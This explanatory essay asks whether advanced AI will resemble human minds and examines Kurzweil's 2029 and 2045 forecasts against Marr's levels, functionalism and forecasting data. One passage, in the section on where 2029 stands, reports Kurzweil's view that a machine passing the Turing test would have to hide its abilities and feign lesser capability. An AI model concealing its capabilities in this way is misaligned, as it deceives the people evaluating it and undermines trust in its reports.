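# Whether advanced artificial intelligence will resemble the human mind

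## What it means for a machine to resemble a human mind

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to build machines that do what people do by thinking, such as answering questions, proving theorems and holding conversations. Philosophers, psychologists and engineers disagree about whether such machines, once they equal or surpass people, will have minds like ours. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005) writes in *The Singularity Is Near* that they will. He forecasts human-level machines by 2029 and a merger of people with machines by 2045, and says the resulting civilization will still be human. Others expect artificial minds that work differently from ours, develop differently or want different things.

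Part of the disagreement comes from the word "resemble". Two people can disagree about whether the same machine resembles a human mind and both be right, because they are comparing different things.

### Five senses of resemblance

Suppose a teacher asks a nine-year-old to work out 7 × 8 and then enters 7 × 8 into a pocket calculator. Both give 56, so on this question the child and the calculator match in behaviour, meaning that the same input leads to the same output. Behaviour is the easiest thing to compare because an observer needs only the questions and the answers. The Turing test measures behaviour, specifically whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation.

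A mind's ability profile is the pattern of what it does well and badly across tasks. The calculator's profile and the child's have almost nothing in common. The calculator multiplies six-digit numbers instantly, while the child takes minutes and may forget to carry a digit. But only the child can solve a word problem about seven friends who have eight marbles each and lose three of them on the way home, and then tell a story about the friends.

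The child and the calculator also reach 56 by different internal mechanisms. The child has probably learned the table by heart, or else starts from a neighbouring fact she is sure of (seven sevens are forty-nine) and adds seven. The calculator runs the same fixed routine on its circuits every time someone presses those keys.

The child and the calculator also differ in their developmental path, the order and manner in which a mind acquires its abilities. The child learned to count, then to add, then to multiply, making many mistakes along the way, while the calculator left the factory with every ability it would ever have. They differ in motives too. The child may want to please the teacher or get out to the playground, but the calculator has no wants.

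A machine can therefore match a person's behaviour, at least on a narrow test, but differ in ability profile, mechanism, development and motives. It is safer to infer similar behaviour from a similar mechanism than the other way round. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) uses "emulation" for a simulation of a system's internal processes detailed enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. By this definition, an emulation of a brain would also behave approximately as the brain does.

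Behaviour is also weak evidence of how human minds work. Psychologists have often explained human reasoning and language by supposing that the mind manipulates symbols according to rules, and they have cited human performance as support. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues that much of this support has weakened because modern neural networks show similar behaviour. If two quite different mechanisms could produce the same performance, the performance alone cannot show which one people use.

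### Marr's three levels

"Mechanism" is an ambiguous word, and a distinction from the neuroscientist David Marr's book *Vision* (1982) helps to separate its meanings. Marr held that fully understanding an information-processing device requires describing it at three levels: what it computes and why, what procedure it uses, and what physical material carries out that procedure.

Marr's example is a supermarket cash register. At the top level, which he called computational theory, the register adds. Marr also explains why it should add rather than, say, multiply. Buying nothing should cost nothing. Neither the order of the goods nor paying for them in two separate piles should change the total. Returning an item should cancel its price. Together, these conditions define addition, whatever machine carries it out.

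The next level is representation and algorithm, where a designer has to choose a way of writing numbers and a procedure that works on them. Thirty-seven is 37 in ordinary numerals, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals. Ordinary numerals make it easy to see whether a number is a power of ten, binary makes it easy to see whether it is a power of two, and Roman numerals make multiplication difficult. There are usually several possible procedures for a given notation. The last level, implementation, covers the wires and transistors, or the nerve cells, that carry out the procedure.

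In Marr's framework, whether two systems have "the same mechanism" depends on the level at which they are compared. He points out that pocket calculators mostly work directly in decimal, whereas general-purpose computers convert to binary and back, so the calculator at least shares a child's decimal notation. He also observes that a child who adds on paper from right to left, carrying as she goes, may be following the same algorithm as a cash register. If so, the child and the machine differ only in material.

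The levels constrain each other only loosely. Two programmers once built a machine out of Tinkertoys, a children's wooden construction set, that ran the standard unbeatable procedure for noughts and crosses. Still, the material favours some procedures over others. By Marr's figures, a brain has about ten thousand times as many connections as nerve cells, while a conventional computer has about as many connections as switching elements. This makes it natural for brains to do many things at once and for computers to do them one after another. Marr did not think this limited what computers could do, since a programmer can rewrite any parallel procedure as a serial one.

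Marr considered the top level, what a system computes, the most important of the three. He wrote that studying perception through neurons alone is like studying bird flight through feathers alone, without aerodynamics. If he was right, a machine and a brain that face the same problem should have much in common in what they compute. Their procedures may still be quite different, and these differences can be seen mainly in errors, because different algorithms fail in different ways under difficult conditions. Based on such evidence from experiments on human perception, Marr and his colleague Tomaso Poggio rejected their first account of how the brain combines the images from two eyes, but kept the underlying theory of the problem.

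Some later writers find Marr's implementation level too coarse. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on how to assess AI for consciousness, equates his top level with behaviour and his middle level with information processing, then splits implementation into three: the causal structure of the hardware, the functions of a living organism, and the organism's coupling with its environment. These distinctions matter to anyone who thinks that bodies matter to minds. Marr's scheme also leaves out developmental path, since it describes a device as it is and not how it came to be that way. His "why" refers to the purpose of a computation rather than a motive, since even the cash register, which wants nothing, has a purpose.

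### Functionalism, and why it does not settle the matter

Functionalism is the view that a mental state's type depends on its role in the system it belongs to, not on what it is made of (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Functionalism*, 2004). On this view, pain is whatever state typically arises from injury and leads to wincing, worry and avoidance. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2008) compares this to a mousetrap, which is anything that traps or kills mice. Likewise, if the essential function of memory is to store information for later use, then anything that does this within a suitable system is a memory, whether it is made of nerve tissue or silicon.

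This answers one objection to machine minds, that they would be made of the wrong material. Many people who work on AI take the point for granted. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge describes an August 1992 workshop on how to build a thinking machine, where participants generally agreed that minds can exist on nonbiological material. They disagreed more about how close computer hardware was to matching the brain's power. One minority thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand, while another minority's conjecture implied a factor of as much as ten billion.

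Functionalism leaves the question of resemblance open because it does not specify which roles a given machine will contain. Kurzweil can argue from it that a machine with the brain's functional organization would have a human mind, whatever its material. His opponents can argue from the same premise that, if only organization matters, every workable organization is a possible mind, and ours is one among very many. For a functionalist, resentment, for example, is a state with a certain role in the life of a social animal, and a machine will have it only if something puts that role there. The Singularity Institute, a research organization later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, dismissed as science fiction the idea that AIs would spontaneously resent their low status as primates do. It considered indifference the more plausible danger, because people need scarce resources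 to survive.

Functionalists also have to decide how finely to describe a role. Chalmers holds that a system that duplicates our internal computational structure as well as our outputs will duplicate the important inner aspects of mentality. A match in outputs alone is a weaker basis for that conclusion, and the philosophers John Searle and Ned Block have argued that a system could behave exactly as we do and still lack understanding or consciousness. In his argument about superintelligence, Chalmers sets their objection aside by measuring intelligence only by behaviour, reasoning that machines with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious. This is a reasonable way to study the machines' effects, but it leaves open how closely their minds would resemble ours.

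### Neural networks and how they learn

The debate now centres on neural networks, programs made of many simple units connected somewhat like nerve cells. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Programmers choose a goal, and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights a little at a time to bring the network's output closer to it.

A large language model is a very large network of this sort that works on text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are all built on such models. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the model goes through an enormous body of mostly human writing, predicting each next token, which is a word or part of a word. The training procedure compares each prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the weights to make that token more probable in similar contexts. Further training usually turns the model into an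 assistant.

Reinforcement learning trains a model through rewards. The model attempts a task, such as a mathematical problem, and a checker scores the result. The training procedure then makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The score measures how good the attempt was but does not provide a human solution to copy, so the model may end up with a method that no person would use.

Engineers know a good deal about what they have trained a network to do, but much less about how it does it. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) makes this point in Marr's terms. Researchers have a firm starting point at the computational level because people wrote down the training goal. But the network's procedure developed during training, so researchers have to infer it from the network's errors and similarity judgements, as psychologists do with people, or look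 for it inside the network.

A model's training goal can affect which tasks it does well. Ku and colleagues describe tests in which GPT-4, a model that OpenAI released in 2023, counted the letters in a list. It was correct 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% when the answer was 29, probably because the number 30 appears more often in text. With a simple cipher, GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable string of words. A person who can count 30 letters can also count 29, so this pattern of ability is plainly not human. Other errors did resemble human ones. GPT-4's estimates of the probabilities of related events were inconsistent in much the same way as people's, and language models, like people, tend to judge an argument valid when they agree with its conclusion. GPT-4 is several generations old, and its scores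 don't indicate how well current systems perform, but they do show that the same machine can make some errors that are typical of people and others that are very unlike them.

### Three meanings of "singularity"

The debate about resemblance developed alongside a debate about runaway progress, and both use the word "intelligence", which different authors use in different senses. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician Irving John Good wrote of an "intelligence explosion". He imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, this machine could design a better one, its successor could do the same, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

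Good thought people would probably build the first ultraintelligent machine in their "own image". He expected it to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, to learn from positive and negative reinforcement, and to need teaching much as a child does. He declined to speculate about the machines it would go on to design, asking, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

Vinge called the change that would follow the creation of intelligence greater than ours the Singularity, beyond which our models would fail and a "Post-Human" era would begin. The mathematician John von Neumann had earlier spoken of technology approaching "some essential singularity" in human history, but Vinge read him as meaning ordinary progress at great speed, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential. He saw four ways to reach it: computers that wake up, networks that wake up together with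 their users, interfaces so close that their users count as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. He therefore included merging with machines well before Kurzweil's book, and he thought that amplifying human intelligence was very likely easier than building a mind from nothing. He also distinguished a human-equivalent mind that merely runs faster from one that is better in kind, suggesting that a dog's mind running at very high speed might never arrive at a human insight.

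Kurzweil describes the Singularity as a period in which technology changes so fast that it irreversibly transforms human life and people merge with the machines they have made. He expects growth to remain finite, although it will look like a rupture to people without enhancements. He thinks it is difficult but possible to say something about what lies beyond the Singularity, and he stresses above all that civilization will remain human.

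Chalmers sorts the uses of "singularity" by strength. In the loose sense, it covers any ever-faster technological change with unpredictable results. In the core sense, it means Good's intelligence explosion, and in the strict sense, it means that speed and intelligence go to infinity. Kurzweil's definition starts from the pace of change, so it is closest to the loose sense, though he too expects machines to redesign themselves in an accelerating cycle. Someone who forecasts "the singularity" may therefore mean that machines will far surpass human minds, or that human minds will advance with them.

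### Four positions

Kurzweil's brain-as-blueprint position is that engineers will work out how the brain operates and build machines on the same principles, so advanced AI will have the same kind of mind as humans. On the possible-minds view, human minds occupy a small region of the set of all possible mind designs, and an artificial mind could fall almost anywhere in that set. Others argue that human thought depends on a living body, feeling and a life among other people, so a machine without these will differ from us however well it talks. A fourth view is that a machine that learns by predicting human-written text will take on much of how people think, even if its hardware and development are nothing like ours.

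## Kurzweil's extrapolations to 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil's two best-known dates are 2029 for human-level machines and 2045 for the Singularity. He derives them mostly from how much computation a fixed sum of money buys. He plots this over about a century, extends the curve, and finds the year it crosses an estimate of what human brains can do. He also has to assume that the right software will be ready when the hardware is.

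### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001) explains the reasoning behind the curve, with equations, in his essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*. He means the law to cover evolution in a very broad sense that includes both biology and technology. Each stage of an evolutionary process produces better methods, which the next stage uses, so the process speeds up. The first cells took billions of years to evolve and *Homo sapiens* took hundreds of thousands, while the World Wide Web went from nothing to worldwide use within a decade. He estimates that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every ten years, which would give the twenty-first century about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate.

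That estimate is hard to check because there is no agreed unit of general progress. Progress in computing is easier to measure, using the calculations per second (cps) that $1,000 buys. Kurzweil calculated this figure for 49 calculators and computers, going back to the machines that processed the 1890 US census. He plotted the results on a logarithmic scale, on which steady exponential growth makes a straight line, and found that the points curved upwards. Computing power per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by the time he wrote.

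His model of this growth starts with two quantities. V is computing power per unit of cost, and W is the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers. He first assumes that power is proportional to knowledge:

V = C₁ × W

He then assumes that knowledge accumulates, and that the amount added at any moment is proportional to the computing power available at that moment, since engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's:

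rate of increase of W = C₂ × V

Putting the first equation into the second removes V:

rate of increase of W = C₁ × C₂ × W

A quantity that grows in proportion to its own size grows exponentially, like money at compound interest. Here the growth rate is the constant C₁ × C₂, so W and V double together at regular intervals.

This gives a straight line on the logarithmic plot, but the data curved. To get the curve, Kurzweil adds a third quantity, N, the amount of money spent on computation, which he takes to be growing exponentially too. Knowledge now increases in proportion to N × V, the total amount of computation. The interest rate therefore rises along with spending, and every time spending doubles, the doubling time of V halves. He calls this "double" exponential growth. (The general formula he prints as the solution is a slip, since its exponent grows only with the square of time. The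 equations themselves do produce double exponential growth, and so does the curve he fits to the data.)

He considers the first assumption conservative, because independent innovations tend to multiply each other's effects. The second is harder to accept, because it allows for no diminishing returns. If knowledge increased only with the square root of computing power, the same derivation would give growth proportional to the square of time, which is far slower than any exponential. The model also fits poorly with his own data, because it implies that a tenfold rise in spending should cut the doubling time to a tenth. In the curve he fits to real machines, the growth rate rises only 3.4-fold over the twentieth century, and spending on computation surely rose by much more than that. The equations show how growth could accelerate, but he takes his dates from the fitted curve.

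Critics often object that exponential growth runs out of resources, as when rabbits reach a new continent and multiply until the food is gone. Kurzweil agrees that this happens to any single technology, which follows an S-curve of slow growth, then fast growth, then levelling off. Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, is one such curve, and he expected it to end by 2019. But he counts it as the fifth technology to carry the trend, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors, and he expected three-dimensional circuits to be the sixth. He thinks physical limits exist but won't matter this century. His evidence that a successor will always arrive in time is that one has done so four times already, which is a reasonable basis for expecting more growth but a weak one for predicting dates.

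### Checking the curve against 2023

The formula that Kurzweil fits to the twentieth-century data is:

cps per $1,000 = 10^E, where E = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

For 2023, the fraction is 1.23. Raising 3.4 to that power gives about 4.5, multiplying by 6 gives 27, and subtracting 11 leaves 16. So $1,000 should buy about 10¹⁶ calculations per second by then, and computing power per dollar should be doubling about every 11 months.

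In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil reported that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power, after inflation, as it had in 2005. He gave the doubling time as about sixteen months. These figures are consistent, since 11,200 is about thirteen and a half doublings, which over eighteen years is one every sixteen months.

The 2001 formula implies a gain of about 220,000-fold over the same years, twenty times what Kurzweil reported. He writes that a dollar now buys 1.6 trillion times as much computing power as it did in 1959, which is enough to calculate the average growth rate before 2005.

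| | 2001 formula | Figures in the 2024 book |
|---|---|---|
| Gain per dollar, 2005–2023 | about 220,000-fold | 11,200-fold |
| Average doubling time, 1959–2005 | 18 months | 20 months |
| Average doubling time, 2005–2023 | 12 months | 16 months |

Growth stayed exponential for another two decades, and on these figures it was somewhat faster after 2005 than before. But the formula required the doubling time to fall below a year, and it did not. The doubling time has averaged sixteen months since 2005, which is also the current rate Kurzweil gives, so there is no sign of acceleration within that period either. In 2010, *How My Predictions Are Faring* still described the growth as "doubly exponential". The 2024 book describes the same trend as a roughly straight line on a logarithmic scale, which indicates ordinary exponential growth.

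The two measures differ. From 2000 onwards, the 2001 projections assume the simple calculations that neural networks need, which Kurzweil took to be at least a hundred times cheaper than conventional ones. The 2024 graph shows the best price-performance that any machine achieved, in computations per second per constant dollar. A change in what counts as a calculation could explain part of the gap. Both sets of figures also come from Kurzweil himself. If they are accurate and comparable, though, a twentyfold shortfall puts the real trend nearly six years behind the formula after only eighteen years.

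### How much computation a brain does

To turn a price curve into a date for human-level hardware, Kurzweil needs to know how much the brain computes. His 2001 estimate multiplies three numbers. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each neuron has about 10³ connections to others, and each connection performs about 200 calculations per second:

10¹¹ × 10³ × 200 = 2 × 10¹⁶ cps

Under the formula, $1,000 buys this much computing power late in 2023, and one cent should buy it by about 2037. For the whole human race, Kurzweil multiplies by ten billion people and gets 2 × 10²⁶ cps, which should cost $1,000 around 2049 and one cent around 2059. All four dates follow from the formula.

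The brain estimate is much less certain than the arithmetic. Kurzweil calls it "conservatively high", but Marr's figure of ten thousand connections per nerve cell would alone raise it tenfold. He also assumes that the brain's computing happens mainly in its connections, and that most of a neuron's complexity keeps the cell alive and contributes little to thought. If processes inside the cell matter more than Kurzweil thinks, the true number could be far higher. Guesses at the 1992 workshop that Vinge described differed by a factor of ten million.

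Kurzweil replies that even an error of several orders of magnitude would move his dates by relatively few years. His formula partly supports this. If the brain does ten times more computation than he estimated, the formula reaches the new target about three years later. A thousandfold error adds eight or nine years, and a ten-millionfold error adds nineteen. But these delays are short partly because the formula assumes that growth speeds up. If growth were steady, with a doubling every sixteen months, the delays would be about four, thirteen and thirty-one years. A tenfold error would still make little difference, but a ten-millionfold error would push a date in the 2020s into the 2050s.

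An error in the other direction would bring the date forward. The estimate also concerns the computation a brain does. A machine might do the same work with less if it used better methods, or need more if it used worse ones, and counting neurons cannot show which.

### The argument for 2045

By the 2001 formula, $1,000 should buy the computing power of all human brains in about 2049, but the argument for 2045 in *The Singularity Is Near* is slightly different. AI Impacts, a research group that studies forecasts of AI, reconstructs that argument step by step on its page *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*.

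Kurzweil forecasts that $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁷ cps in the early 2030s. The world was already spending more than $10¹¹ a year on computation in 2005, and he expects this to reach $10¹² by 2030. That is a billion times $1,000, so it would add about 10⁹ × 10¹⁷ = 10²⁶ cps of new capacity each year, which matches his estimate for all living human brains combined.

Kurzweil does not call this the Singularity, because he thinks it won't yet expand intelligence profoundly enough. By the mid-2040s, he expects $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ cps. At that price, the same annual spending would add 10³⁵ cps, a billion times the capacity of all human brains, and he places the Singularity at this point.

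AI Impacts finds it unclear why Kurzweil sets the threshold at a billion times all human intelligence. That might make sense as an upper limit, by which something drastic must surely have happened. But doubling the world's thinking capacity in a single year, which his model puts in the early 2030s, would presumably also change life a great deal, so the model could equally support a date a decade or more earlier.

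The choice of threshold also makes the date depend heavily on the speed of growth. Going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ cps per $1,000 takes about thirty doublings. To fit them between the early 2030s and the mid-2040s, computing power per dollar would have to double every five or six months. That is faster than even the 2001 formula, which still has a doubling time of about eight months in 2045. At the sixteen months that Kurzweil reports in his 2024 book, thirty doublings take forty years, so the threshold would be reached in about 2070. Spending ten times as much would bring that date forward by only about four and a half years. Kurzweil nevertheless writes in the same book that "we have kept on schedule for the Singularity."

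AI Impacts also points out that Kurzweil compares the computers built in one year with all the brains in existence, when he should count all the computers in existence. The group suspects that this makes little difference, and a quick calculation supports that. If capacity doubles every sixteen months, each year's production is about 1.7 times the previous year's. Even if no computer ever wore out, the total in use would be only about two and a half times the latest year's output, which would bring the date forward by less than two years.

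Kurzweil also argues that machine intelligence will be better than ours for a given amount of computation, because machines are more accurate and can always run at peak capacity. AI Impacts replies that having some advantages doesn't make a machine better overall. A pocket calculator, for example, is more accurate at arithmetic than any accountant and never tires, but it can't manage the accounts.

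The most serious gap is software. In the 2005 book, Kurzweil accepts that hardware is "necessary but not sufficient" and expects the software to come from reverse engineering the brain to find its principles of operation. According to AI Impacts, he argues that this will happen in time because the resolution of brain scanning doubles every year, databases of brain scans and models also double about every year, and researchers quickly turn new data into working models. Understanding of the brain should therefore grow exponentially as well.

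The first two steps are about data, and more data doesn't necessarily bring a proportional increase in understanding. The argument needs a reason to think that it does in neuroscience, and Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, argued that it doesn't. AI Impacts adds that Kurzweil never measures software progress in years or on the same scale as hardware progress. He shows that software progress is fast in some sense, but not that the software will be ready by 2029.

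### Kurzweil's forecasting record

Kurzweil often answers doubts about his predicted dates by pointing to his earlier predictions. In his 2010 review, he graded the 147 predictions for 2009 that he had made in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). He judged 115 entirely correct and 12 "essentially correct", meaning that they would come true within a few years, for a combined 86 percent. He marked 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong.

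The share of predictions judged correct depends a great deal on who is judging. Earlier the same year, Kurzweil had counted 108 predictions in the same book and judged 102 of them correct or essentially correct, the science journalist John Rennie reports in *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (IEEE Spectrum, 2010). Rennie argues that many of the predictions are worded too loosely to fail. In 2005, Kurzweil told an audience that computers would "disappear" by 2010, becoming so small that they would be embedded in clothing and the environment. Rennie replies that if Kurzweil meant people would carry smartphones, many in the audience already had one.

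Some of Kurzweil's own grades illustrate the problem. He predicted that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery by 2009, and he marks this as true partly because people wore iPod nanos as pins or on their sleeves. He also marks as true his prediction that three-dimensional chips would be in common use, because many image sensors used them. IEEE Spectrum cites a forecast from a 2008 market survey that such chips would have only about 6 percent of the non-memory semiconductor market even by 2015.

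According to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*, assessors other than Kurzweil judged 12 percent of his predictions for 2019 true, 12 percent weakly true, 15 percent weakly false and 52 percent false, and could not decide on 10 percent. They thought he had done considerably worse than for 2009. These predictions differ from the ones he graded himself and were made twice as far ahead, so the two scores are not directly comparable. Still, the gap between the 86 percent he gave himself and the assessors' combined 24 percent for true and weakly true is too large for the longer horizon alone to explain, given how generously he graded himself.

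Any such percentage also depends on how difficult the predictions were, since a forecaster can raise his score by adding safe ones. The kinds of predictions he got right are more informative. The false predictions for 2019 included phone calls that routinely carry three-dimensional images of the speakers, and a convincing artificial sense of touch in widespread use. Both concern what people would build with cheap computing and whether others would want it. *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right*, The New Republic's review of the 2024 book, credits him for his long-range forecasts of computing power. That seems fair for the general trend, even though the 2001 formula predicted much faster growth than occurred. The forecast for 2029 mostly concerns what machines will be able to do, which is harder to predict than computing power.

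### Where 2029 stands in late 2026

In his 2024 book, Kurzweil repeats his forecasts that a machine will pass a valid Turing test by 2029, which he first predicted in 1999, and that the Singularity will follow around 2045. He has a $20,000 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor on the 2029 forecast, under rules that Kurzweil describes as much harder than other versions of the test.

Many people in the field once thought Kurzweil's date of 2029 absurdly early. A 2018 survey of AI experts produced a combined forecast of about 2060. The forecast on Metaculus, a website that combines many forecasters' predictions, hovered between the 2040s and the 2050s while Kurzweil was writing his first drafts. By May 2022 it matched his date, and later it moved for a time to as early as 2026, which he notes made him a relative pessimist.

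Kurzweil's date of 2029 no longer looks extreme beside forecasts from 2026, though these vary widely. In late July 2026, the Metaculus forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI) were August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system", one before and one after 2029. The Forecasting Research Institute got much later dates from its surveys of experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records). In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, assuming it arrives before 2100. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

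Much of the gap comes from the definitions. Kurzweil's test covers only written conversation. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition requires a machine to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. A machine could converse like a person for years before it could do the work of very good professionals in all these occupations, from tax law to structural engineering. So Kurzweil could win his bet in 2029 and the institute's experts could still be right about 2050.

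Kurzweil points out that by the time a machine can pass his test, it will have to pretend to be less capable than it is, since solving any mathematical problem instantly would give it away. He expects its abilities to exceed those of the best humans in most fields. By his own account, the first machine to pass will have to hide a mix of abilities quite unlike a person's, which makes the test an odd way to judge whether machine minds will be like ours.

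### Amount of computation and kind of mind

The curves measure calculations per second, whatever the calculations are for. A computer that performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second can use them to forecast the weather, render a film or predict the next word of a sentence. If the estimate for the brain is right, a computer that matches it could run something as complex as a brain, but this doesn't make the result any more likely to be a humanlike mind.

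A computer can match the brain's total calculations per second with very different hardware. By Kurzweil's figures, each connection in the brain performs about 200 calculations per second, while the electronic circuits of 2001 were already around ten million times faster, so a computer needs far fewer parts. He adds that engineers wouldn't design circuits to work the way neurons do.

Kurzweil considers the software more important than the hardware. He expects machine minds to be humanlike because he thinks engineers will take their software from the brain, but the price of computing cannot show whether that will happen.

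## Kurzweil's argument that machine intelligence will be human in kind

Kurzweil expects machine minds to be human for three reasons: engineers will copy the brain's design, the machines will learn from human culture, and people will join the machines to their own brains. Any one of these predictions could be wrong even if the others were right, and each supports a different kind of resemblance. Copying the brain's design would give a machine our mechanisms, learning from human culture might give it our knowledge and manners, and joining it to a brain would make it part of a person, whatever it was like before.

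### Copying the best available example

In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil calls reverse engineering the brain the most compelling way to get the software of intelligence, because the brain is the best available example of an intelligent process. He sees two uses for a detailed brain scan. Engineers could recreate a particular person on a computer, memories included, or they could work out the methods each brain region uses and build machines that use them too. He expects the second use to come first and to be more common. Kurzweil (2007) predicts human-level AI in 2029 and copies of individual people in the 2040s.

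Working from principles is easier partly because the brain's design is far smaller than the finished brain. Kurzweil estimates that a full record of an adult brain's connections and their chemistry would take thousands of trillions of bytes. The human genome holds only about a billion bytes, much of it repetitive, and he estimates that the brain's initial design takes up about a hundred million bytes, roughly the size of Microsoft Word at the time. Experience then makes the brain more than ten million times as complex.

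Kurzweil's estimate of a hundred million bytes for the brain's initial design is probably too low, because a genome builds a brain only inside a living cell and a growing embryo, which contribute information of their own. Even if the estimate is right, a machine with that design would have only about a ten-millionth of the information in an adult brain. It would have to get the rest from experience, so on Kurzweil's figures, copying the design can do little to make a mind human unless the machine also lives a human life.

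Kurzweil's main example of successful copying is a software model of human hearing by the engineer Lloyd Watts. Watts used studies of particular types of neuron and their connections to build five parallel pathways, and the program locates and identifies sounds in real time with many of the properties of human hearing. This is evidence that engineers can turn anatomy into working software, but it comes from an easy part of the brain. One of the pathways compares the time at which a sound reaches each ear, which is a clearly defined task. Nobody can state as precisely what the brain computes when someone decides whether to take a job in another city.

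Kurzweil treats the human design as a starting point. Once engineers understand the methods a brain region uses, he expects them to refine and extend those methods, run them on much faster circuits, and add the other techniques they already have for building intelligent machines.

### One algorithm for the neocortex

In *How to Create a Mind* (2012), Kurzweil proposes a theory of how the neocortex works, since this is what engineers would be copying. The neocortex is the layered outer part of the mammalian brain, which people use for language, planning and abstract thought. In an interview with the journalist Brian O'Keefe, *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?* (2013), Kurzweil said that it consists of a module of about 100 neurons, repeated about 300 million times. In his theory, each module learns to recognize a pattern, the modules form a hierarchy, and all of them run the same algorithm.

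In reading, for example, modules low in the hierarchy would recognize strokes, those above them would recognize letters, and those higher still would recognize words. When a module finds its pattern, it signals the modules above it, which send predictions back down. A favourable 2014 review of the book on the website Fourmilab gives the example of a reader who sees the letters "appl" followed by a smudge. On Kurzweil's theory, a module for "apple" would already have most of what it needs, so it would prime the module for "e", which would then recognize the smudge as that letter. The reviewer offers this as an illustration, without claiming that the brain literally works this way. Genes lay down the wiring inside each module, while learning sets the strength of those connections and adapts the wiring between modules.

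The review gives two pieces of evidence for a single algorithm. The brain regions that handle speech, vision and movement have nearly the same physical structure, and after an injury one region can take over another's work, within limits. If the theory is correct, engineers' task is much smaller than the brain's size suggests, because they need to understand one module and then make a very large number of copies.

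Kurzweil told O'Keefe that his theory "runs counter to the spirit of a lot of neuroscience". Many neuroscientists think that different regions run different algorithms for different functions. Anatomy gives this view some support, because the neocortex isn't uniform. The layer of cells that receives much of the incoming sensory signal is thick in the main visual area and very thin in the main motor area. Anatomists have used such differences for more than a century to divide the cortex into dozens of areas. Recovery after brain injury is limited, which also suggests that regions can adapt to new work but aren't interchangeable.

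Even if the neocortex were perfectly uniform, that would not show that it uses the same algorithm throughout. Uniform tissue is a similarity at what Marr called the level of implementation, and the same material can carry out many procedures, just as identical memory chips can hold a chess program or a payroll.

Kurzweil's earlier writing also fits the theory poorly. In 2001, he described the brain as "hundreds of specialized regions" and expected engineers to model them one at a time. Both accounts can be true, because much of the hearing system that Watts modelled lies outside the neocortex. But then a copy of the neocortex leaves out much of the brain. In his 2024 book, Kurzweil notes that the cerebellum, an older structure at the back of the brain, contains more neurons than the neocortex.

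Most neural networks with many layers can also be described as hierarchies of trained pattern recognizers. Kurzweil takes this as a point in his favour, and in the 2024 book he describes such networks as re-creating the powers of the neocortex. But the description also fits a network that only detects corgis in photographs, which has nothing like a human mind. To show much about resemblance, Kurzweil needs the theory's specific claims, such as the 100-neuron module and the single algorithm, and neuroscientists have most reason to doubt these.

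### A human education

Kurzweil's second reason depends much less on the brain's design. In 2001, he predicted that by the second decade of the century computers would read on their own and understand what they read. People could then have them read all the world's books, magazines and scientific journals. Later the machines would gather knowledge for themselves, on the web and in the physical world. Kurzweil (2020), in *celebrating*, a selection of his essays for the fifteenth anniversary of *The Singularity Is Near*, writes that people will have to educate a machine, just as they do a biological system.

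Kurzweil's forecast of how engineers would train AI was good, because pretraining a language model comes close to having it read everything. Language models now provide evidence on whether a machine that learns from human writing also comes to think as people do.

Kurzweil nevertheless expects a machine's education to differ from a person's. He expects a machine to complete the equivalent of twenty years of schooling in weeks or days, and then to pass on what it has learned by copying. He and his colleagues spent years teaching one research computer to recognize continuous speech, playing it thousands of hours of recordings and correcting its mistakes. Any other computer could then load the result in seconds. A person who has learned French or read *War and Peace* can't copy that knowledge to a friend, who has to do the same work.

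This difference affects more than speed. Because each person knows only some things, and others can't access that knowledge directly, people have to explain themselves, ask for help, trust what others tell them and specialize. A billion machines that share everything they learn would have little need to do any of this, even if they learned it all from human books.

Machines that learn from people can also outperform them. In the 2024 book, Kurzweil explains that a neural network can reach well over 90 percent accuracy when only 60 percent of its training examples have correct labels. If the wrong labels are random, they largely cancel out, while the correct ones reinforce each other. In Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008), Kurzweil also expects machines eventually to create their own next generation without human intervention, which would leave later machines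 further removed from human designers and teachers.

### Kurzweil's concessions

Kurzweil agrees with his opponents that intelligent machines would differ a good deal from humans in what they can do, because he expects the first machine that passes his Turing test to be hiding superior abilities.

Kurzweil also accepts that people often won't understand how the machines work. In the 2024 book, he explains why AI researchers gave up trying to write intelligence as rules. Rules interact, and a set of n rules has 2ⁿ − 1 combinations in which something might go wrong, which is 31 for five rules and 1,023 for ten. At some point, adding a rule to correct one mistake tends to cause more than one new mistake. Neural networks avoid this problem because nobody writes the rules, and Kurzweil considers it a key advantage that they let people solve problems "without understanding them". The drawback is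 that a network can give the right answer with no explanation of how it got there. He adds that for some tasks technology already produces results beyond what people can understand.

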